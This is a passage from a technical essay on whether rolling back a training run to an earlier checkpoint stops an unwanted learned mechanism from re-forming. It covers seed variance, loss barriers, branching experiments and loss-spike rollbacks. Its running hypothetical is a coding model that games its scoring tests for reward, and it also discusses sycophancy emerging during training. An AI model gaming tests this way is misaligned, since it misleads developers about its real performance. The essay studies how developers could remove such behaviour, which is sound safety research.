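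McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that a model is equally likely to settle into, so small accidents determine where a run ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found that the runs with better syntax and the runs that relied on the shortcut lay in separate low-loss regions.

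Accuracy on swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66% across runs, but the average was 19%, and guessing would have given 50%, so most runs used the shortcut most of the time. A developer who disliked the shortcut and re-ran the fine-tuning once would probably have got it again, perhaps in a weaker form. On passive sentences, the runs used the shortcut almost every time. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", the models had to reject the claim that the senators helped the managers, and no run got more than 4% of such pairs right. Two mistakes that seem to come from the same shortcut can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on chance.

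This experiment is closer to a rollback than the bracket experiment is, because all the runs branched from the same trained weights. However, it resembles a rollback to the start of fine-tuning. BERT had not yet trained on the inference task at the branching point, so no run had made progress towards either solution. A run resumed from the checkpoint at step 8,000 has already had 8,000 steps of the same training.

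### What an average over seeds hides

When the outcomes of training fall into two groups, the average over runs can be seriously misleading. If a share $\pi$ of runs scores $a$ on some test and the rest score $b$, the average is

$$m = \pi a + (1 - \pi) b$$

and many different combinations of the three numbers give the same $m$. Suppose ten re-runs of the coding model game the scoring tests on 30% of tasks, on average. Perhaps every re-run games about 30% of the tasks. Or perhaps three of them game every task and the other seven never do, in which case the developers could simply keep one of the seven.

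Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found both patterns in a single task. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This requires finding the main verb of the sentence. A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in the training data fit both rules. With three layers, 80 seeds clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%. Fifty-six networks at 100% and 24 at 0% would also average 70%, so the average alone would not show whether the seeds clustered or split.

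Zhao and colleagues used such splits to explain *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow. In one experiment they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each network size. The smallest networks all failed. Slightly larger ones split abruptly into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not. The share of successful networks then rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size might therefore see the ability appear suddenly, even though only the probability of learning it had changed.

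Average accuracy can even fall while the networks that have the ability improve. In a counting task, widening the networks had this effect over a certain range because fewer of them succeeded.

These groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the test answers, a score that can vary smoothly, so pass-or-fail scoring alone does not explain them.

They also tested larger models that began from trained weights. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, to random values. They then continued training the whole model on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most models scored close to zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. At 10%, one group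 stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every model reached roughly the guessing level or better. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with the 10% mixture. The distribution of overall training loss across the 80 resets had a single smooth peak, so developers could not have used the loss to tell which group a run belonged to.

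This split has a different cause from the split in the bracket task. Learning the answer format lowers the loss on exam questions in the training data, so the models that failed to learn it had missed something useful, and more examples or a larger model closed the gap. With the statements and questions, moving to a larger network produced the split, and some seeds kept the cruder rule even when every other sentence in the training data encouraged the better one. If an unwanted structure is useful but hard to find, a re-run that lacks it may only need more training to acquire it. More training gives less reason to expect the structure if the re-run has settled on an equally good alternative, because switching would not lower the loss.

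### How much of this survives a late checkpoint

One reply is that separate runs differ very little. Jordan (2023) points out in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that part of the variation between runs comes from the test, since two networks that are equally good overall will still get different scores on any finite set of questions. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Base on a small language task, the test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but Jordan estimated that it was only 0.21 over the whole distribution of such examples. Picking the best seeds barely helped, as the top 15% on one set of examples beat the average by just 0.09 points on another.

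The result did not hold for BERT-Large. Its estimated standard deviation on the same task was 2.08 points, which corresponds to about 100 times the earlier variance. So even average performance can depend noticeably on chance when fine-tuning is unstable.

Where Jordan's result does hold, it concerns average performance on familiar inputs, where the argument from equally good solutions also predicts little variation. McCoy and colleagues' runs differed by 1.2 points on MNLI but by 66 points on swapped sentences. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a related pattern in the predictions of the Pythia models. Runs with different seeds made similar predictions for tokens that the finished models could predict very easily, and their predictions were more alike for function words such as "the" than for nouns and verbs. Runs seem to converge where the data determines the answer. Jordan's work implies that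 a re-run will probably match the original in overall quality, which is good for developers who want the same model without one unwanted behavior.

A more serious objection is that most of this evidence comes from fresh starts. Twenty of the 90 three-layer bracket networks (about 22%) scored below 10% on the separating strings. If a developer rolls back one of those 20, the chance that Equal-Count returns could be anywhere from 22%, if every network's checkpoint still has the same chance of forming it again, to 100%, if each network's rule is already fixed. Kwok and colleagues found that small perturbations matter less as training proceeds, which suggests that the chance rises towards 100% for later checkpoints, but how quickly it rises for a particular structure has to be measured.

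A large model's training data also leaves fewer ties between rules than the bracket data does. A huge and varied dataset will contain at least a few examples that separate most pairs of rules, and even a small difference in loss can push training toward one of them. McCoy and colleagues suggest using more representative training data to make runs agree. The argument therefore probably applies only to behaviour on inputs that are rare or absent in training, where developers would be least likely to notice a problem.

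### Which structures depend on chance

The structures most likely to vary between runs are those that another solution can replace without raising the loss. But training must also reach the replacement about as easily. Two-layer bracket networks, for example, hardly ever used Equal-Count, even though it would not have raised their loss. The broadly harmful answers in Zhang and colleagues' financial-advice experiment may be another such case.

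Whether the training objective favours the coding model's test-gaming mechanism depends on the task. On tasks the model can solve properly, honest code and test-gaming code earn the same reward, so a second run could settle on either. On tasks that are too hard for it, only gaming earns any reward, so the objective favours the mechanism. The chance that the mechanism returns should therefore depend on how many of the training tasks are beyond the model's ability. If many are, reshuffling the data is unlikely to prevent its return for long.

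Before a re-run, the developers may be able to check whether training can replace the mechanism without losing reward. If an earlier run with the same recipe reached as much reward without the mechanism, such a replacement is possible, though training may not be able to reach it from the checkpoint at step 8,000.

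## How far back the run must be rewound

At some point in a run, chance stops affecting whether a given structure forms. If the developers roll back to a checkpoint after that point, the structure returns however they reshuffle the data, so they need an earlier checkpoint to have a chance of a different outcome. The developers at step 10,000 need to know whether their checkpoint from step 8,000 is early enough. Researchers look for such points by *branching*, which means copying a checkpoint, training the copies separately and measuring how far apart they end up. Most of these experiments test when a run settles into one region of low loss. That is easier to measure than when chance stops affecting a particular structure, but the two may happen at different times.

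### The branching experiment

The standard version comes from Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. It has four steps:

1. Train a network to step $k$ and copy it.
2. Train both copies to the end, each with its own data order.
3. Compute the loss at evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights.
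4. Record how far the loss along the line rises above the loss at its ends.

Each point on the line is itself a network, in which every weight is a mixture of the two trained values. The rise is the *loss barrier*. For final weights $w$ and $w'$ and loss $L$, Kwok and colleagues define it as

$$B(w, w') = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \big[ L(\alpha w + (1-\alpha) w') - \alpha L(w) - (1-\alpha) L(w') \big]$$

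The last two terms subtract the loss expected from a straight line between the two ends. If $B$ is close to zero, the networks are in the same low-loss region.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the calculation. It turns an input $x$ into $abx$. Suppose the right answer is always $x$, so that the loss is $(ab-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (1.25, 0.8) both give zero loss. Halfway between them is (1.125, 0.9), whose product is 1.0125, so the barrier is only about 0.0002. The weights (−1, −1) also give zero loss, but halfway between them and (1, 1) is (0, 0), where the network always outputs 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1.

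All three of these networks compute exactly the same function. A high barrier therefore shows that two runs ended in separate regions, but not that they behave differently.

### When data order stops mattering

Frankle and colleagues branched five image classifiers at many points in training. They measured the barrier in classification error instead of loss, and called a network stable if the error rose by less than 2% along the straight line between the final weights of two branches.

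| Network | Images | Stable to data order from |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | The start |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | Step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | Step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data (20%) |

Branching the four larger networks at the very start raised the error midway along the line between the trained copies' weights to the level of random guessing. Training for a few per cent of the run, or at most a fifth, before branching removed this barrier.

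In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, late branches end up close together because of the network's state at the branching point, not because they have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues tested this by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run after branching, no matter when they branched, and restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

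Exactly when a network becomes stable depends on the measurement. The table uses error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any branching point tested. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with ResNet-110 and also measured how sharply the loss surface curves along the line between the copies. A bump in curvature remained at branching points late enough that the bump in loss had gone. Copies with no loss barrier between them may therefore still settle in different parts of the same region, and which part each copy settles in is determined later than the loss barrier suggests.

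### Perturbing a single copy once

In Frankle and colleagues' experiment, the two copies receive different data at every step after the branch. This resembles an ordinary re-run, but it does not separate the network's sensitivity at the branching point from the effects of all the noise that follows. Kwok and colleagues separated them by making training deterministic, so that two unperturbed copies stayed identical to the end, and then changing the weights of one copy once. Both copies then trained on the same data in the same order.

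The experiments used two kinds of perturbation. One imitates an extra training step on a randomly chosen batch, and the other adds random noise to the weights in all directions. The size of each is expressed as a fraction of the size of the network's weights at initialization.

For ResNet-20 on small photographs, a batch perturbation of 0.01% at the start of training produced a large barrier at the end. Even when the perturbation was shrunk further by applying it to fewer weights, changing a single weight was enough. That change is well below the level of hardware noise. So if the developers rolled all the way back to the initial weights, rounding differences alone could send the second run to a different region.

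The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only a perturbation of 10% of the initial weights produced any barrier.

A barrier is only one way of measuring divergence, and the toy network above shows how it can mislead. Kwok and colleagues compared the final networks in four ways:

- **Distance between the weights.** This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers.
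- **Loss barrier.** They computed it on the training data.
- **Loss barrier after realignment.** An algorithm first reorders the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible. If the two differed only in the order of their neurons, the barrier should shrink.
- **Difference in representations.** They fed both networks the same images and compared the outputs of the last block of layers. The result is an angle, from 0 for matching representations to $\pi/2$ for unrelated ones.

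Realignment did not lower the barriers, though a better algorithm might have found a reordering that did. But the representations also differed more where the barriers were higher, so the perturbed runs had probably learned somewhat different functions.

At the start of training, random noise and batch perturbations both caused high barriers, and the direction of the perturbation made little difference. Later, the networks withstood random noise better than batch perturbations of the same size. A run that no longer responds to reshuffled data might therefore still respond to some other change, but the branching experiments on data order do not show which changes would work.

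### Starting from a trained network

Many unwanted structures would form during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which start from a network that already has useful weights. Pre-trained networks were generally far more stable than random ones. Kwok and colleagues, for example, trained a ResNet-50 on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another. When they perturbed it by 0.001% or 1% near the start of fine-tuning, the barrier was zero to two decimal places. The weights still ended about 39 and 40 units apart, respectively, so the smaller perturbation moved them about as far as the larger one, and neither took them out of the region.

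Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the longest-trained checkpoint gave the highest barriers. Longer pre-training also made OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, less stable in some cases when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They speculate that a heavily trained model can become brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs. Still, developers who roll back to the beginning of fine-tuning cannot assume that pre-training has already determined where the model will end up.

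A language model may settle early in pre-training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained pairs of GPT-2 models with 124 million weights that were identical bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step they replaced one of the 256 sequences in the batch for one model of each pair, then kept everything afterwards the same. The final weights within a pair were 44.1% as far apart as those of models with different seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. Replacing one sequence disturbs training much less than changing the data order for the rest of the run, so a re-run from step 200 with a new data order might well have ended further away.

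### Whether a shared region fixes the structure

Given these results, the coding model had probably settled into a region well before step 8,000, at least if its training was due to end soon after step 10,000. Whether its gaming of the tests was also settled by then depends on how closely a network's region corresponds to its behavior.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuned text classifiers separated by high barriers generalized differently. They took the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on sentence pairs, computed the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between every two models, and grouped the models that had low barriers between them. This produced two groups, and the 12 models in the smaller one treated a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words. On test pairs that share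 words but differ in meaning, these 12 averaged 9.6% accuracy, while the others averaged 30.1%. On ordinary sentence pairs, the two groups' accuracy differed by half a percentage point.

They also followed 100 models through fine-tuning on a different task, recognizing duplicate questions. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved into the group that generalized better, while models near the middle of either group moved further towards its centre. More training would therefore not have moved a model from deep in the worse group into the better one, and a model's region partway through training predicted its final strategy fairly well.

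The evidence is limited even for text classifiers. On the duplicate-question task, the two groups differed by only 1.2 points on the test designed to separate strategies. On a grammar task, 47 of 48 models fell in one group. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with longer pre-training, showed no clear groups.

Models in the same region also varied a great deal, which matters more for a rollback. In the larger group, accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Juneja and colleagues mixed the weights of two models that relied on the shortcut and got a lower loss on those pairs than either model had, so the region contained better solutions than training had found. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still had different representations.

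Two networks can lie in the same low-loss region and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network outputs $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the two inputs are always equal in training, and the right answer is their common value. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss. So does every point on the line between them, because $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ there, which means the loss barrier is zero. But on the unfamiliar input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

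If the developers dislike the reliance on $x_1$ and roll back, re-running plain gradient descent will produce the same habit, whatever the data order. The two weights always receive the same gradient, so training never changes the difference $w_1 - w_2$. The initial weights therefore determine the habit before the first step, and only changing them would change it. In a larger network, re-runs could still change another habit long after the original run has entered its final region. The loss barrier would be zero in both cases.

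Two networks can share a region and still differ in a structure that formed after they branched. A barrier measurement can show that a rollback went far enough back to reach a different region, but not that rolling back to a later point would bring the same structure back.

A measurement of predictions, taken at several branching points, points the same way. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, branched small language models at four stages of training and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. They measured disagreement as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the branches' pooled prediction and each branch's own. They then compared it with the disagreement between fully independent runs. For branches that separate at step $b$ of a run of length $T$, the share of disagreement lost to the common history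 was about

$$0.857 \left( \frac{b}{T} \right)^{0.445}$$

At the four branching points, the formula gives:

| Training completed before the branch | Disagreement that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 66% |
| 62.5% | 30% |

There is no sudden point of commitment in these figures. For copies that branch after 20% of training, the formula still gives 58% of the full disagreement, although all of Frankle and colleagues' image classifiers were stable on test images by then. This comparison is only suggestive, because the networks are of different kinds and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure barriers. The formula must also fail near the end of a run, because it gives 14% of the full disagreement for copies that branch at the last step, which are identical.

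For a branch at 80% of training, such as step 8,000 of a 10,000-step run, 22% of the disagreement is predicted to remain, so a second run from there would still make somewhat different predictions. But this figure is an average over all predictions, and a particular mechanism could be completely settled by then or still undetermined.

Developers who train only LoRA weights should expect less variety between branches. In that study, pairs of LoRA branches from the latest checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than pairs in which all the weights could change.

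### Why the last clean checkpoint may be too late

Rolling back to the latest checkpoint on which the monitor finds nothing wastes the least training, but it may not go back far enough. The monitor detects a structure only once it exists, and the structure can become more likely to form well before then. For example, the coding model might first learn to recognize test files for good reasons. It would then have little more to learn before it could write code that passes only those tests, but a monitor that looks for the finished mechanism would still find nothing.

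Parts of a mechanism can be present very early. In three language models with about a billion weights each, a screening test could identify 67% of the heads in a circuit after 0.3% to 2% of training, according to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026). Those circuits continue repeated sequences, which is an ordinary skill, and the researchers knew to test for it. Developers who don't know what to look for would probably notice an unwanted circuit much later.

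The formula for a checkpoint that has already led to the structure once shows what a deeper rollback can gain. Write $p_t$ for the re-formation probability from the checkpoint at step $t$, always judged at the same later step. With $q$ again the share of fresh starts that form the structure, the expected chance of a return after a rollback to step $t$ is

$$r(t) = \frac{E[p_t^2]}{q}$$

If the re-run varies in the same ways as the original, then the average of $p_{t+1}$ over everything that could happen in the next step is just $p_t$. It follows that

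$$r(t+1) = r(t) + \frac{E[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2]}{q}$$

The added term cannot be negative, so on average, rewinding further never makes a return more likely. It makes a return less likely only if it undoes steps in which the probability changed.

Suppose every run has a 50% chance of forming the mechanism until step 5,000, when random variation in the data raises the chance to 90% in half the runs and lowers it to 10% in the other half. The monitor first detects the mechanism at step 9,000. If the run is rolled back to either step 8,000 or step 6,000, the expected chance that the mechanism returns is 82%, so the extra 2,000 steps of rollback make no difference. Rolling back to step 4,000 lowers the chance to 50%. Going back further would not help, because all runs have the same chance until step 5,000.

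### Plotting the chance of a return against depth

These probabilities describe an average over many runs. To learn about the run they actually have, the developers would need to branch it several times from each of several checkpoints. For example, they could take the checkpoints at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, and train ten copies of each to step 10,000 with reshuffled data. They would then test every copy for the mechanism's function and for its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks, and plot the share that had it against the depth of the rollback. With invented results, the curve might look like this:

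| Rollback to step | Steps discarded | Branches with the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 10 of 10 |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 9 of 10 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 4 of 10 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 3 of 10 |

The run became mostly committed to the unwanted structure between steps 4,000 and 6,000, long before the monitor detected anything. Rolling back to step 4,000 would be worthwhile, but going back further to step 2,000 would gain little or nothing. With ten branches, the standard error of a share near one half is about 16 percentage points, so the difference between the structure returning in three branches and in four is within sampling error.

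The branches should vary the same things that the real re-run will vary. Training some of the clean branches for longer would also help, because a structure that is missing at step 10,000 may still appear later. Perturbed branches in grokking experiments address more directly whether a missing structure is only late.

The main obstacle is the amount of training required. The forty branches in the table need 200,000 training steps, twenty times the original run. The developers could avoid many of these steps by testing a middle checkpoint first and then moving earlier or later depending on the result. Or they could plot the curve for a small model and hope that commitment comes at a similar stage in the large one, although the spread from 1.5% to 20% among Frankle and colleagues' larger networks is a reason to doubt it.

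There appears to be no published curve of this kind for an unwanted structure. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues come closest. They branched training at four depths, but they measured average disagreement, not an unwanted structure. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) branches a trained network to find what causes it to change. Some copies receive new examples and others the same number of duplicates, so a difference between them must come from the new information. This design suits comparing training recipes from one checkpoint, but it does not vary how far back the branches begin. Rollbacks in large production runs do not provide the curve either, because developers choose the depth to get past numerical problems.

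*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy, the unwanted tendency to give in to a user's opinion, through 85 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. For each pair of checkpoints, it correlates their patterns of sycophancy across test items. The correlation with the finished base model was at most 0.15 until late in pre-training, then rose to 0.65 in the last stage. Checkpoints late in the preceding stage resembled one another closely, but the base model kept little of their pattern. A stable unwanted pattern can evidently give way to another within the same run. This comparison shows when the final pattern appeared, but it can't show how early that pattern became likely, because it follows a single run and none of the alternatives that could have branched from it.

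The three-layer bracket networks of Li and colleagues would be a good place to first measure how often a rule returns after rewinding a run by different amounts. The networks are tiny, so they take little compute to train, and a short test shows which of the two rules a network follows. Someone could save checkpoints from a few of the runs that ended with Equal-Count, start a hundred new runs from each checkpoint, and see how far back they must rewind before the rule stops returning.

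## What happened when large runs were rolled back after loss spikes

Developers of large language models often roll back a run because of a *loss spike*, a sudden jump in a training loss that is otherwise falling smoothly. Some spikes pass within a few steps, while others ruin the run. After a rollback, the run repeats the same steps, so developers see whether the spike returns. They roll back to save the run, not to make a planned comparison as in the branching experiments, but they do so at full scale.

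When the loss spiked during training of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, its developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the data near the spike. They also trained on the same batches again from different checkpoints, and the spikes did not recur, according to *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026). The spikes must therefore have depended on the model's state at the time as well as on the batches.

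*K2-V2* (2025), a report on a model with 70 billion weights, describes an automatic version of the procedure. A program looks at the loss over a window of recent steps and restarts the run if the lowest value is above one threshold and the highest is above another. The first condition filters out narrow spikes, which often correct themselves. Wide ones sometimes harm the model's performance on other tasks. If the program saves a checkpoint every $I$ steps, a spike at step $t$ sends the run back to step

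$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{I} \right\rfloor \times I$$

The depth of the rollback thus depends on where the spike falls between checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, a spike at step 199,538 rolls the run back 38 steps, while one at step 199,740 rolls it back 240.

### Rollbacks in the K2-Horizon run

*K2-Horizon* (2026) covers the family of six models that succeeded that model. The largest has 375 billion weights and trained for 450,000 steps in two phases, each with its own step count. After a spike, its developers normally returned to the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. They went back further in 40 cases, 35 of them after a spike, and the paper uses the word "rollback" only for these deeper returns. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens of training.

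One longer rollback worked on the first attempt. At step 84,114, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. Training restarted from step 82,001 and passed through the same steps without a spike. A shorter rollback might also have worked.

Near the end of the first phase, short rollbacks failed repeatedly. The loss jumped to about 18 near step 199,555, and the developers resumed the run from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of ten resumes from that step, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps. The developers then went back to step 196,000. The run got past the steps where the loss had spiked, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500, presumably using the new checkpoint saved there after the longer rollback.

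More spikes followed near steps 199,860, 199,900, and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times but got past this stretch only after returning to step 200,000.

| Spike near step | Shallow return | Deeper return |
|---|---|---|
| 84,114 | None described | To 82,001: no spike |
| 199,538 | To 199,500: five of six attempts that reached the step spiked | To 196,000: no spike at that step |
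| 200,520 | To 200,500, more than forty times: no lasting progress | To 200,000: the run got past |

The spike recurred in five of the six shallow attempts, which is the closest figure here to a re-formation probability, although it measures the return of a spike rather than a learned structure. With six attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The deeper return to step 196,000 counts as only one independent attempt, because the four later resumes probably shared its history. One of the six shallow attempts also passed the trouble spot, so the deeper return may have succeeded there by luck. Luck is a less plausible explanation at step 200,520, after more than forty resumes, even if some of those stopped before they reached the trouble.

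The checkpoint at step 199,500 would have passed any check of the loss, which was still normal 38 steps before the spike. The size of the gradient wasn't a useful warning sign either, because across the whole run it predicted spikes only in the last ten steps before they began, when its rise may already have been part of the spike. A checkpoint can therefore look normal when a spike is already likely, and the previous section suggested the same for learned mechanisms. From the developers' choices, we can tell only that this spike became likely somewhere between steps 196,000 and 199,500.

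Engineers chose the depth of the 40 deeper rollbacks case by case and rolled back again when an attempt failed, so the 40 can't be treated as separate trials and used to calculate a success rate. The paper also reports 184 spikes on discarded branches in the first phase and 83 in the history that led to the final model. A spike that came back on several attempts is counted several times, so these figures don't show that rollbacks removed more than two thirds of the spikes.

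### Whether each attempt saw the same data

If a spike recurred at the same step after each resume even though the batches came in a new order, that would suggest the model was close to failure regardless of the data. If the order stayed the same, a particular batch could be the cause.

The training data probably came in the same order after each rollback. *K2-Horizon* calls the resumed stretches "replays", and two of the smaller models, with 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights, provide indirect evidence. They received identical batches at every step, even though the developers made one deeper rollback in the first run and five in the second. If those rollbacks had reshuffled the data, the batches would no longer have matched. The 375-billion-weight model used the same training software.

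The attempts were not exact replays, because the spike began a few steps earlier or later in some of them and did not occur in one. They were most likely re-runs that differed only in small numerical details such as rounding. If so, those differences had just 38 steps to grow before the troublesome batches when training resumed from step 199,500, but more than 3,500 when it resumed from step 196,000. The model would then have diverged further from the original run by the time it trained on the same batches. A deeper rollback can therefore change the outcome even if the data stays the same.

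### Bad luck or an unstable model

One explanation of loss spikes is that a batch that would do no harm at another time produces a damaging update because of the current weights and optimizer state. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) take roughly this view in *Every FLOP Counts*, their report on the Ling models, the largest of which has 290 billion weights. When their system detected a spike, it skipped the update, saved the batch and mixed its examples into later batches at random. If the spike persisted, the system lowered the learning rate for that step.

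Putting the data back makes sense only if the examples are harmless under other conditions. Zeng and colleagues found that the procedure worked better than leaving spikes alone, and they saw no wide spikes once they combined it with other stabilizing measures. Those measures included extra loss terms that kept parts of the network in balance, so it is hard to say how much the reinsertion contributed. Counting how often the reinserted examples set off another spike would be the most direct test of whether spikes come from unlucky combinations rather than from the examples themselves.

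The other explanation is that the model's weights and optimizer state have become unstable, so the batch that sets off the spike is only the first of many that could. Chen and colleagues found support for this in small models, which they trained at unusually high learning rates to provoke spikes. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent level and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps earlier. This only postponed the spikes, which returned soon afterwards.

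In the same experiments, the timing of the spikes also depended heavily on the data. At the peak of one spike, the model's worst prediction was for the fragment "ery" after a text ending in "The Command", which would have completed "Commandery". Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss on that prediction from 610 to 12.7. But the fragments that triggered such errors followed no pattern that developers could have used to filter them out in advance. Adding adjustable scale factors to the network's normalization layers, a small change, worked much better. When Chen and colleagues did this and kept the seeds the same, all five runs trained smoothly, whereas all five had spiked without the change.

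The K2-Horizon family offers a comparison at larger scale. The paper measures how far the loss $y_t$ lies above its recent median $m_t$, in units of its typical fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826 \, \mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, and a spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5. By this measure, the final history of the 3.7-billion-weight model has 225 spikes and the 36-billion-weight model's has 30, although both models were trained on the same batches in the same order at the same peak learning rate. If certain batches caused spikes in any model trained on them, the two counts should have been much closer. The models differ in design as well as size, so the comparison does not show why the smaller one had more spikes.

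In both accounts, the data and the model's state each play a part, but the accounts differ over how long the dangerous state lasts. If it is brief, the run is safe once it has passed the batch in question, whereas if it persists, the next batch that can trigger a spike will do so. A lasting state fits what happened after step 199,538 better, since the run hit three more trouble spots within the next thousand steps. Going back to step 196,000 apparently changed the model enough to get it through one batch without a spike, but did not make it stable.

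The second phase of that run began with the same weights but a fresh optimizer state, a brief learning-rate warm-up and a new data mixture. The rate of deeper rollbacks then fell from 13.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 steps. Replacing a bad optimizer state would explain the improvement, but the new data might too.

The learning rate may affect how long a run stays prone to loss spikes. In K2-V2, whose learning rate fell gradually, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. In the K2-Horizon runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, between 43% and 67% of spikes came that early. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the constant rate is the likely reason for the difference. If so, a run that gets past one spike at a high learning rate remains at risk of others for longer.

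### An instability that builds up unseen

Chen and colleagues also studied a slower failure, in which training looks normal for a long time and then deteriorates permanently. It begins in the final layer, which scores every possible next token. The optimizer can push all the scores in the same direction, a little at each step. This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, since only the differences between scores affect the model's predictions.

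The common 16-bit training format, however, keeps only two or three significant digits. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 5, which makes the second about 2.7 times as likely as the first. If both scores drift up by 600, the format rounds 604 and 605 to the same number, so the tokens become equally likely. In Chen and colleagues' smallest models, lower precision in the final layer made the failure happen sooner. With 32-bit numbers in that layer, training stayed stable to the end for all five seeds.

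They did not test rollbacks on this failure, but returning to a recent checkpoint should not help. The scores drift long before the loss changes, so the latest checkpoint with a normal loss already contains most of the drift. Returning to a much earlier checkpoint would remove it, but the drift would start again under the same recipe, so the developers would also have to change the precision or the optimizer.

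### From a spike to a learned mechanism

When a rollback gets a run past a loss spike, that is weak evidence that a rollback would keep the coding model's test-gaming mechanism from returning. A spike raises the loss, so training acts to reduce it as soon as it begins, whereas training strengthens test-gaming because it earns reward. The spike near step 199,538 also seems to have depended on the model seeing particular batches at a particular point in training, but many different coding tasks could teach the model to game its tests.

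The loss monitors that trigger these rollbacks can also miss a large change in behaviour. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model lost about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and 15 on school mathematics, with no spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the developers tested.

Late detection limits the choice of checkpoint. The K2-Horizon developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one per 5,000 steps. This suits loss spikes because their monitor checks the loss every half hour. If the developers of the coding model did the same and noticed the test-gaming late, the checkpoint from step 8,000 might no longer exist, and they would have to go back to step 5,000.

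## When a structure is late rather than absent

Suppose the developers return to step 8,000, train again, and find no test-gaming mechanism at step 10,000. The second run may have settled on honest code for good, or it may form the mechanism at step 10,300. Let $f$ be the share of runs from the checkpoint that would form the structure if they trained for long enough, and let $F(T)$ be the share of those runs that have formed it by step $T$. The re-formation probability is then

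$$p(c, R, T) = f \, F(T)$$

Testing at a single step measures only the share of re-runs that have formed the structure by then, which depends on both how many ever will and how early they do. If 20% of re-runs contain the structure at step 10,000, perhaps only 20% ever will, or perhaps all of them will and most haven't yet. To tell these apart, the developers need to know how much the *onset* varies between runs. The onset is the training step at which a structure or behaviour first passes a stated threshold.

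### Adding numbers on a clock

The clearest examples of late structure come from grokking, the long-delayed generalization that evhub cited as evidence of low path dependence. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Grokking*, after training small transformers on tables of arithmetic. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because only the remainder after dividing by 12 counts. The task used 97 instead of 12, which gives 9,409 possible sums. The network trained on some of the sums and had to predict the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

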